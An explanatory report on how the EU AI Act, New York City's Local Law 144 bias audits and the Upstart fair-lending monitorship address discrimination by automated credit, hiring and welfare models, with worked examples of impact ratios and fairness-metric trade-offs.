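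The change in the test came after criticism from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, from January 2026, they supported the extension in principle. They accepted that although processing sensitive data carries risks for the people it describes, failing to find a bias can harm many more people later. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems can include every system that might do serious harm.

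The EDPB and EDPS objected mainly that the proposal would make the exception too easy to use. They wanted to restore the "strictly necessary" standard for everyone and, outside the high-risk list, to limit the exception to cases where bias could have sufficiently serious effects. They asked for examples of such cases. They also found it unclear whether the proposal required the new users to look for bias or only permitted it.

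The legislators met most of these objections. They restored strict necessity and gave the example of a risk-scoring tool for public permits or licences that could shut some groups out of a service. They also stated that the wider permission creates no obligation to test. But they did not explicitly limit the permission to serious effects. Outside the high-risk list, a possible bias need only be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A developer could probably bring many ordinary biases under "fundamental rights", so the strictness of the necessity test will matter a great deal.

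Article 4a took effect on 27 July 2026, well before the duties it supports, so that providers can start testing early. It could help with several problems researchers have found in language models. A developer could use ethnic data to test whether a general chatbot treats speakers of a minority dialect worse, and an employer could check a hiring tool on its own applicants. But they have little legal incentive to run such tests. A test that found a gap could become evidence in a rejected applicant's lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer might advise the employer not to run one.

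### The delay and the missing standards

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed fields, such as credit, hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Parliament and Council said the main reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and that the national authorities needed to enforce the rules were being set up slowly. In a press release, EDPB and EDPS (2026) expressed concern about the delay and asked the legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency.

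The 16-month delay can have lasting effects, because the Act largely exempts systems already in use when the high-risk duties start to apply. If the bank puts its model into use in November 2027, the duties will apply only if the bank later makes significant changes to the design. If one copy of a product is on the market before the deadline, later copies of the same model are exempt too. Systems meant for public authorities, which would include a welfare model like Amsterdam's, must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private bank's model could stay exempt indefinitely.

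This exemption gives companies a reason to release systems early and then avoid changing their design. That is a bad incentive when newer versions are fairer, as they were with the face recognition software that British police were slow to replace. It is also unclear whether retraining the same model on newer data counts as a significant change in design. If it does, a bank that retrained its model on corrected data might lose its exemption.

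Until the duties apply, companies must still obey the GDPR and equality law. They have time to prepare, but the technical standards meant to guide them are unfinished. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, a detailed technical text that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing two relevant ones. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the one on datasets (prEN 18284) defines ways to measure qualities such as representativeness and completeness. The one on bias (prEN 18283) covers both biased data and biases that come from the model's design.

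Davenport outlined a June 2025 draft of the dataset standard. The draft covered data from planning and collection to retirement, and had separate passages on removing bias from raw data and from *annotations*, the labels that people attach to the data.

Work on both standards has been slow. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026. These included a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. In January 2026, experts worked on the bias and dataset standards for three days in Delft, and hoped to send both to the Commission by 15 June, before a public consultation. Luxembourg's standards body still listed both as under development in July (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026).

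The other two standards could still be ready in time, judging by the one on quality management. Its draft failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, but the finished version was out by July. Until the other two are ready, companies have only weaker guidance. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of the standards bodies, lists two documents from 2024, one on data quality and one on treating unwanted bias, but points out that neither is a standard.

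### Which biases the data rules reach

Article 10 deals most directly with sampling bias. Its requirements on representative data and data gaps would have given the makers of early face recognition programs good reason to collect more photographs of darker-skinned women. It is unclear whether "sufficiently representative" data must include enough pictures of every group, however small, or must match each group's share of the population. The Act supports the first reading by requiring data to have suitable statistical properties for the groups on which the system will be used.

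Label bias is harder to address, but Article 10 covers more of it than its requirement for error-free data would alone. The provider of the American hospital score would have had to state what its medical bills were supposed to measure. If it had said patients' need for care, anyone who read the document could have asked whether the bills measured that need equally well for Black and white patients. But Article 10 strictly requires the provider only to formulate the assumption. Whether the provider must also test it depends on how thoroughly regulators expect it to examine the data for bias.

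Article 10 also asks providers to watch for outputs that influence later inputs. This happens when a bank refuses loans to everyone in one district and so never learns who there would have repaid. Article 15 requires providers to reduce such feedback in systems that keep learning after release.

Some biases come from how a system is set up or used rather than from its data. The choice of cut-off for a credit score or a face match, for example, falls mainly under Article 9, on risk management, and Article 13, on instructions for users. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it would do little about police officers who choose to scan more people from minorities, however well the software works.

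A supplier that builds hiring software on another company's language model cannot inspect the web pages the model learned from. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply. This could include access to test the model, which would probably reveal more about its bias than a description of the pages, since much of the bias in these models comes from text with nothing obviously wrong in it.

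Article 10 mainly regulates how a provider handles data, and it doesn't forbid unequal results. The bank must take "appropriate" measures against the biases it finds, but it could comply and still refuse one group more often than another. A refused applicant who wanted compensation would generally have to rely on equality law. But the EU's equality directives on goods and services cover only race or ethnic origin and sex, while Article 10 also covers biases that harm fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination by age or disability. The bank may therefore have to look for bias against elderly borrowers, even though those directives don't prohibit it.

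The Act can also help people who bring discrimination cases. Public bodies that enforce equality law may request a provider's documentation through the authority that supervises the AI market. For example, a table of a bank's error rates by ethnic group could be enough to make the bank prove that it had not discriminated. A refused applicant would have little chance of producing such a table alone.

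### Whether the law should name a fairness measure

The Act does not specify a fairness measure or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to their purpose, and to make sure the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Providers choose the metrics and thresholds, and in most cases they also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

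The choice of metric can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the bank's model behaves like the invented tool in the COMPAS example, where 60% of the flags were right in both groups, but the false positive rate was 40% in one group and 17% in the other. The bank will report no gap if it has chosen the reliability of flags as its metric, and a gap of 23 points if it has chosen the false positive rate. Having to define the metrics beforehand stops the bank from switching after a bad result in the final test, but a bank that has already tried several prototypes will know which metric makes its model look best.

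There are good reasons not to set one fairness measure for every system. The Act covers hiring, credit, welfare and many other uses, and the most harmful kind of mistake varies among them. When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect system can equalise every measure. A single number could also conflict with European equality law, under which a gap's lawfulness can depend on whether it is justified, whatever its size. Companies would also tend to treat the number as a safe limit.

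Industry has reason to want more certainty, however. The Parliament and Council admit that late standards made compliance a heavier burden than expected. A bank that cannot tell which gap a regulator will accept may spend a great deal on lawyers, or do no more testing of sensitive groups than it must. The people affected also lose out, because if two banks choose different measures, a customer or campaign group can't compare them, and each bank can describe its model as fair.

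Leaving the measure out of the law also passes part of the decision to the unelected committees that write standards. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the German standards body DIN, the standard on bias includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the final text relied too heavily on that wording, a company could avoid having a bias counted by writing a specification that allows it. The hospital software was presumably specified to predict cost, and it did that well. Much will depend on how far the standard requires providers to justify their specifications.

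Faster standard-setting has made the question of who decides more pressing. The law firm CMS reports that supporters think the faster procedure balances urgency with transparency because it keeps a public consultation, while critics say that having fewer drafters weakens the "core principle of consensus". A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, concerned the range of experts on the AI committee. The complainant asked for the experts' affiliations and, according to Ombudsman documents, argued that standard-setting must follow the EU's principles on transparency and participation. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman told the Commission's president that the Commission's reply of February 2026 had clarified several aspects of its role.

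The arguments for flexibility justify letting providers choose a measure, because no single measure suits every high-risk system, but they don't justify letting providers report only the measure they chose. Article 13 requires a system's instructions to state how well it performs for particular groups, but only "when appropriate", and the instructions go to deployers, not the public. The EU could require every provider to publish selection rates, false positive rates, false negative rates and false discovery rates for each group large enough to test. Providers would still choose which gap to reduce and explain why. This would take little extra work, since all four rates come from the same four counts.

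## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. Unlike the EU, the city chose which fairness measure to apply to hiring software, and since July 2023 it has required employers to publish the audit results. But few employers have published an audit, and the prescribed calculation can miss large gaps between groups. In a study of about 4 million real applications, the average across all positions looked acceptable, but Black applicants were at a clear disadvantage in about a tenth of them.

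### What employers have to do

The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for a job or promotion in the city, if it replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, counting software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a résumé-scoring program 40% of the weight, and a written test and a phone call 30% each, needs an audit, but one that uses the same program and weights all three equally does not. Earlier research cited in Gerchick and colleagues' study of the audits found that industry lobbying helped shape this definition.

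A covered employer must have had the software audited within the past year by an independent auditor, one who did not help develop it and has no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the software and what the software will assess. It can do this with a notice on its careers page. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation.

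The audit must compare men with women, racial and ethnic groups with one another, and combinations such as Asian women and white men. It does this with the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from the city's rules, the software selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 / 51.7, or 0.84. Under a federal rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*, regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of *adverse impact*, an unequal result that can lead to a disparate-impact case. Native American women in the example are just below that threshold, at 0.79, because the software selected 7 of 17. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90, so regulators also consider whether a gap could be due to chance.

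Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, four-fifths or otherwise. In another of the city's examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the software without breaking this law, although a rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

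For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in late 2023. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, although *Applied and Filtered* describes the result as 5% of "covered employers". An employer without an audit might use no such software, or might have decided that its software fell outside the law's definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell a breach from a lawful exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

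Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8, but this is weak evidence about hiring software in general, because employers with poor results have a reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, with the published audit as evidence. In a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fell below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

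The law also relies on applicants to read the audits and avoid employers with bad results. The students often found no audit report after clicking through more than 15 pages. None of the 13 distinct reports they found explained its figures well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Publicity seemed to push face recognition companies to improve, but there researchers had chosen the companies, run the tests and announced the results themselves.

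### What the published audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 116 audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier count less than it seems to, because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If 3% of ratios were below 0.8 and they were scattered at random, about half of such audits would have at least one.

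Missing information about applicants' race and sex makes many of the ratios unreliable. Applicants don't have to give these details, and 83% of the audits lacked them for some people. In several audits, far more applicants had missing details than complete ones. The city requires auditors to report how many applicants had missing details but leaves those applicants out of the ratios.

Suppose an audit shows that the software selected 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If they were all Black and the software rejected them all, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 / 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the software selected them all instead, the ratio would be 1.27.

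By this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures are worst cases, not estimates of how many tools have adverse impact, but they show that some of the reassuring ratios are weak evidence that a tool has no adverse impact.

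If there are too few records of the software's real use, auditors can also use *test data*, which means any other data. About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor produced the scores with a random number generator, which will give every group about the same result however the real software behaves. In another report, every group had exactly the same selection rate. Realistic test data can also mislead, since some language models that looked fair in a plain test showed bias when given a real company's instructions.

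When an employer has real records, the auditor may pool them with records from other employers. Gerchick and colleagues think it likely that reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies, all about software from the vendor HireVue, included results from the same analyses. Pooling is legal and gives the auditor larger samples. But an applicant to one of these companies can't tell how much of the data came from that company, or whether the company's use of the software is better or worse than the average.

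For software that scores applicants, the city compares groups by their "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, rather than by how many people the employer would select. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the selection rate is 5% for women and 15% for men, a ratio of 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting the gaps at every level of the scores, which would reveal this disparity. A simpler fix would be to calculate the ratio at the cut-off the employer uses.

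Some companies claimed much more for their audits than the figures could support. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. The law sets no pass mark, so auditors are free to set their own. One auditor marked tools as having "passed" even when most applicants' details were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

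### The state comptroller's findings

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies, as *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports. They also made 12 test calls to see how the city handled complaints, and the city directed only three correctly.

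The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received two. The comptroller pointed out in a newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that applicants often don't know that software has screened them. They are supposed to learn this from the notice, but an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to post one, so its applicants are the least likely to know they have grounds for complaint.

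The department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI carries out many of these bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.) The department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took charge of the department in January 2026 under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in an October speech he emphasised enforcing existing laws against technology companies.

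It is unclear how much of this effort will go into hiring audits. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote in 2025. The first priorities under Levine were hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). In the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the city council has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

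### How an average can hide adverse impact

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they could still miss important gaps between groups of applicants. Suppose an employer uses the same software for two jobs, and 100 people from each of two groups apply for each job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Job 2 | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
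| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

The software disadvantages group A in the first job and group B in the second. Each ratio is well below four-fifths, but an audit that pools the two jobs will show perfect equality. The federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule apply to each job separately. The city's example of an audit appears to merge applicants for different jobs, and even for different employers.

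Pooling results across jobs can also make fair software look biased. Suppose the software selects 80% of applicants from both groups for one job and 20% of both for another. Each group has 100 applicants. If 80 from group A apply for the more selective job and 80 from group B apply for the less selective one, with the rest applying for the other job, the software selects 32 people from group A and 68 from group B. The pooled ratio is 0.47, even though the software selects both groups at the same rate for each job. Employers therefore have their own reason to want separate results for each job.

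### Four million applications to pymetrics

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured differences in real hiring that averages hide. It used records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software screened 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor could not edit or veto the research.

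The vendor pymetrics screened applicants with online games instead of résumés. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, the employer picked at least 50 current employees to play the same games. The vendor then trained a model to distinguish these employees' results from those of random people in its database, and the model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, 42% of applications scored too low to be recommended, and employers usually rejected those.

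The label records whether someone is a current employee whom the employer picked, so if managers had hired people like themselves, the model could learn to do the same. How people play the games could also act as a proxy for race. Pymetrics, the vendor, knew of these risks and tried to remove bias from each model before use. It paid for a study in which outside researchers examined seven of its models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

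Across all applications, no racial group's ratio fell below four-fifths. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each group at every position where it had at least 30 applicants. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below four-fifths and the gap was statistically significant. Because hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, they also corrected for the number of tests.

| Group | Share recommended, all applications | Impact ratio, all applications | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
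|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

Positions with adverse impact on Black applicants received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied for at least one such position. Some press reports mistakenly give the first figure as the share of applicants. If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced. The figure for Asian applicants was higher, at 29,320, because many more of them applied.

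Unlike in the two-job example, the gaps mostly ran in one direction. White applicants rarely faced adverse impact, so gaps against them could not have cancelled out the others. More likely, the many small gaps diluted the few large ones. Even averaging over similar jobs hid the problem. Among computing and mathematical jobs, 16.7% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, yet the ratio for the whole category was 0.81.

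Bommasani and colleagues did not establish why the vendor's precautions failed. Perhaps the people pymetrics used to check a model differed from those who later applied. In Amsterdam, a correction that worked on old welfare applications also failed on new ones.

Black applicants don't necessarily do worse with this software than without it. In an earlier experiment with fictitious résumés, researchers found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. The two figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which method is fairer, but they suggest that returning to ordinary screening would not eliminate discrimination.

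Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, presents the study as showing that tools can pass a bias audit "while still discriminating". This slightly overstates the findings. The records end before New York began to enforce its law, and the researchers reproduced the kind of calculation the city accepts instead of examining one of its audits. Adverse impact may also be lawful if the test measures something the job requires. Bommasani and colleagues could not check this because they had no information on how well anyone would have done the job. They also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a fairer model that worked equally well.

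The data have other gaps. About 62% of applicants did not state that they belonged to one of the four groups, and those who did may not be typical. The researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result, partly because they had to leave out positions with too few applicants whose group was known. Many of the applicants lived outside the United States, so American law would not protect all of them. The records cover one vendor's games up to 2022, so they are weak evidence about software that reads résumés now.

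### Rejected by the same software everywhere

Pymetrics kept applicants' game results for 330 days, and the next employer might use the same results and sometimes even the same model. An applicant who failed one employer's screening therefore had less reason than usual to hope for a different decision from the next. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none, compared with the roughly 3% expected if each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and also found more people rejected for every position than chance would predict.

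They found no such excess in the earlier experiment with fictitious résumés, and suggest that relying on one vendor causes the excess. But the fictitious résumés were designed to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ, and a weak one may deserve to be rejected everywhere. When the researchers ran 939 real applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody was unsuitable for every job. A bias audit wouldn't detect this kind of exclusion, because the people rejected everywhere may not be concentrated in any one race or sex.

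### What a better audit would need

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors calculate impact ratios for each position. An employer could fairly object that many positions attract too few applicants for a reliable ratio. With 20 applicants from each group, selecting 10 from one and 14 from the other gives a ratio of 0.71, the same as in the example with 100. Software that treated the groups identically would produce a gap at least that large by chance about a quarter of the time, compared with about one time in 200 in the larger example. The auditor could report each ratio with its margin of error, and combine small positions only where the jobs and the model are the same.

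Even an accurate impact ratio does not measure how well the software identifies people who can do the job. An employer that chose applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1.0, while a fair test of a skill that one group has had less chance to learn could have a ratio of 0.7. Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the test for any screening device under the federal Civil Rights Act is whether it "actually measure[s] what the job requires". In a better audit, the auditor would ask the vendor for evidence that its software meets this test and publish that evidence beside the ratios. Pymetrics, for example, would have to show that people who play its games well also do the job well.

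An audit of the software alone also misses what people do before and after it runs. *Applied and Filtered* examined about 497,000 records from a public employment agency in Barcelona, where staff choose the search terms, a vendor's platform finds candidates and staff draw up the shortlist. Men and women did equally well overall, but women's impact ratio was 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's workforce but did not appear in the records. An impact ratio can't reveal this exclusion because it counts only people who apply. New York's audits would also miss it because they do not cover age. Gerchick and colleagues recommend adding age, disability and pregnancy.

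They also propose that employers register an audit with the city before they use covered software, and that the city publish all the audits on one website. Applicants would then not have to search for them, and employers could not quietly replace an old report. But this would not affect employers that had decided their software wasn't covered. To include them, the city would have to widen the definition to cover any software that influences who gets an interview, or require employers to explain why they are exempt.

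Employers' strongest objection is that they risk being sued even if the software is valid and the gap is lawful. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered legal protection to employers that publish an audit. A city can't change federal law, but Congress could give employers a limited time to fix problems found by their own audits. This would encourage honest testing, though applicants rejected in the meantime should keep their right to sue. Employers also complain about complexity. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which generally opposes heavy regulation of business, points out that Illinois has had its own rules on AI in employment since January 2026. A standard audit format would make compliance simpler and results easier to compare.

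Vendors have no duties under Local Law 144, although they build the models and usually hold the data. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court is considering whether a vendor can itself be liable for discrimination. Vendors might reasonably object to giving an auditor their trade secrets. Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting auditors run whatever tests they like through a remote connection, without seeing the model's internal settings.

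A vendor that voluntarily shares its records takes a risk that its competitors avoid. Pymetrics did so and is now publicly associated with the adverse impact that researchers found, while nobody can say whether other vendors' software is worse. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their study will discourage others from sharing data or even asking applicants about race. They suggest that legislators consider making access for researchers compulsory, as the EU has done for the largest online platforms.

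## Lending and the search for a less discriminatory model

A bias audit can show that a model disadvantages a group, but it can't show whether the developer could have built a fairer model that worked as well. A lender can try to find out by training many models on the same loan files and comparing their accuracy and their gaps in approval rates between groups. This can change which model the lender chooses, but it doesn't correct faults in the data. American credit law gave lenders a strong incentive to make such comparisons until 2026, when the federal government removed much of that incentive.

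### Three steps and many possible models

A disparate-impact case against a lender follows the same three steps as the case about the stockroom's height rule. The claimant shows a gap in approvals, and the lender answers that its model predicts defaults. The claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, in this case another model that works as well with a smaller gap.

For decades the third step had little effect. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) explains that claimants could not easily discover whether an alternative existed, and defendants had little incentive to look for one. Machine learning makes alternatives easier to find because many models can be about equally accurate and still differ in other ways, including fairness. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*, and *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*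 (2024) reviews the literature on it.

Suppose two models each misjudge 100 of 1,000 applicants. One relies on length of credit history and wrongly refuses many recent immigrants. The other relies on rent payments and misjudges different people. A developer who measures only accuracy has no reason to prefer either model and may pick the more discriminatory one by accident. *The Legal Duty to Search* argues that less discriminatory alternatives exist "in nearly all cases", so lenders should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for one.

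That is easiest to accept when the fairer model costs nothing. Suppose instead that a bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, group 1 | 600 (60%) | 590 (59%) |
| Approved, group 2 | 450 (45%) | 500 (50%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Defaults | 52 of 1,050 loans (5.0%) | 57 of 1,090 loans (5.2%) |
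| Profit | $239,000 | $231,500 |

Model B approves 50 more people from group 2 and 10 fewer from group 1, and the bank's profit falls by 3%. The bank could argue that Model B meets its needs less well. A refused applicant could reply that five extra defaults are well within normal year-to-year variation.

The law is unclear on who is right. Some courts have asked for an alternative that is "equally effective", but the federal housing department's looser 2013 wording required only that it serve the lender's interests. When the lender Upstart let outsiders search for a fairer version of its model, the outsiders knew of no directly comparable court decision, and they and Upstart never agreed on an answer.

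### Why Upstart agreed to a monitor

Upstart runs an online platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans, which banks and investors fund. Its model considers unusual facts about applicants, such as their education. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports by the law firm that monitored Upstart, explains how the monitoring began. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged applicants who had attended colleges that mainly served Black or Hispanic students more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, and several senators wrote to the company. In December 2020 Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint an independent monitor.

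Upstart had already changed its model to group colleges by graduates' income instead of students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted the income figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for colleges of that kind, the model treated the college as 10% above the average for other colleges.

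The monitor found no evidence that any single input acted as a close proxy for race, but Black applicants' impact ratio was below 0.90, the level below which the monitor looked for alternatives. Upstart kept the exact ratio confidential. A model can therefore produce a large gap even when no single input is an obvious proxy. The monitor's tests could not rule out proxies that form inside the model when it combines several inputs.

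### How the monitor searched

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the third report in the series, describes the search. The monitor's team used an optimisation program to try leaving out many different combinations of Upstart's inputs, and also varied the settings that govern how the model learns. After each change they retrained the model and measured its accuracy and approval gaps. They would not recommend a model that created a significant new gap for another group, significantly worsened an existing one, or predicted risk much less accurately for one group.

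They also had to decide how much accuracy a fairer model could lose. Upstart measured accuracy by how well its model predicted the cash a loan would bring in, which depends on both defaults and early repayments. It divided its data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until it had tested on every part. The average error varied with the choice of test data, and the monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points, meaning the average would fall within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time. The monitor argued that Upstart accepted this uncertainty whenever it released a model, so an alternative less than 10 points worse should count as accurate enough.

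Most candidates failed, but the monitor examined two closely.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Both models would have narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants. Model 4 would have brought every group's impact ratio to at least 0.90, but it exceeded the 10-point limit. It would also have resulted in loans to more people likely to default, who may be worse off with a loan they can't repay. Model 2 was within the limit and predicted defaults as well as Upstart's own model did. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor asked Upstart to apply the method to future versions.

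The profit figures probably overstate the loss. They were calculated as if Upstart's existing model was exactly right about every borrower, so any model with different predictions was bound to look worse. But the existing model overpredicted defaults. The figures also leave out people whom Upstart would refuse but who would repay. The losses would fall on the banks and investors, while Upstart would gain because it earns a fee on each accepted loan. Upstart worried, though, that disappointed investors would take their money elsewhere.

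### Why the two sides could not agree

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search, but rejected the 10-point tolerance. It argued that its business depended on making the most accurate predictions possible, and that the right test was to compare the two models directly on the same data.

An invented example shows why the tests disagree. Suppose the existing model's errors on five sets of loans are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points, and an alternative does exactly 5 points worse on each set. The existing model's average is 500, with a standard error of about 7. The alternative's average is 505, so it passes the monitor's test. But it was worse on every set, so by Upstart's test it is clearly less accurate. Upstart's test is better for telling whether a difference exists, but the monitor objects that a real difference can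 still be too small to matter.

The monitor's tolerance doesn't measure the cost of errors to investors either. With 15 rounds of testing instead of five, it would have shrunk from 10 points to about 5, although a point of error would cost investors the same amount. Model 2 would still have passed, but narrowly. A lender with much more data could end up with almost no tolerance.

A more serious problem with Upstart's standard is that it would rule out most alternatives. A developer tunes the existing model to maximize one measure of accuracy, so a model that also aims for a smaller gap will usually score a little worse on that measure. The monitor warned that if an alternative has to match the existing model's accuracy exactly, even elaborate testing risks becoming "window-dressing".

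It would be better to set the tolerance in terms of defaults or profit, and to look at what the lender accepts elsewhere. The monitor reports that some lenders keep using a model until one common accuracy score has dropped by 5%, and allow fairer alternatives the same drop. A lender that accepts a loss of accuracy to avoid rebuilding a model can hardly call the same loss unacceptable when it would reduce discrimination. Upstart usually updated its model only for a gain of at least 1 point, which suggests that it could have accepted alternatives less than 1 point worse.

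Upstart proposed its own search method, *adversarial debiasing*, in which a second model detects group disparities in the first model's results and the first model is trained to reduce them. Upstart said this could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not check the claim. Because of the method's cost, Upstart planned to use it for approval gaps mainly when the impact ratio fell below 0.80. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without an agreement, and the monitor's reports don't show that Upstart ever adopted a less accurate model because it was fairer.

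### Whether the gains would last

The monitor also tested whether a loss of accuracy persists when conditions change. It trained two models on loans made before December 2018, one with all of Upstart's inputs and one with fewer inputs and a smaller gap. On other loans from the same period, the fairer model was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better on two of the five parts of that data. This suggests that some of the accuracy a lender gives up would not have lasted, but the evidence is weak because the monitor had used data up to 2021 to choose which inputs to drop, which gave the fairer model some advantage.

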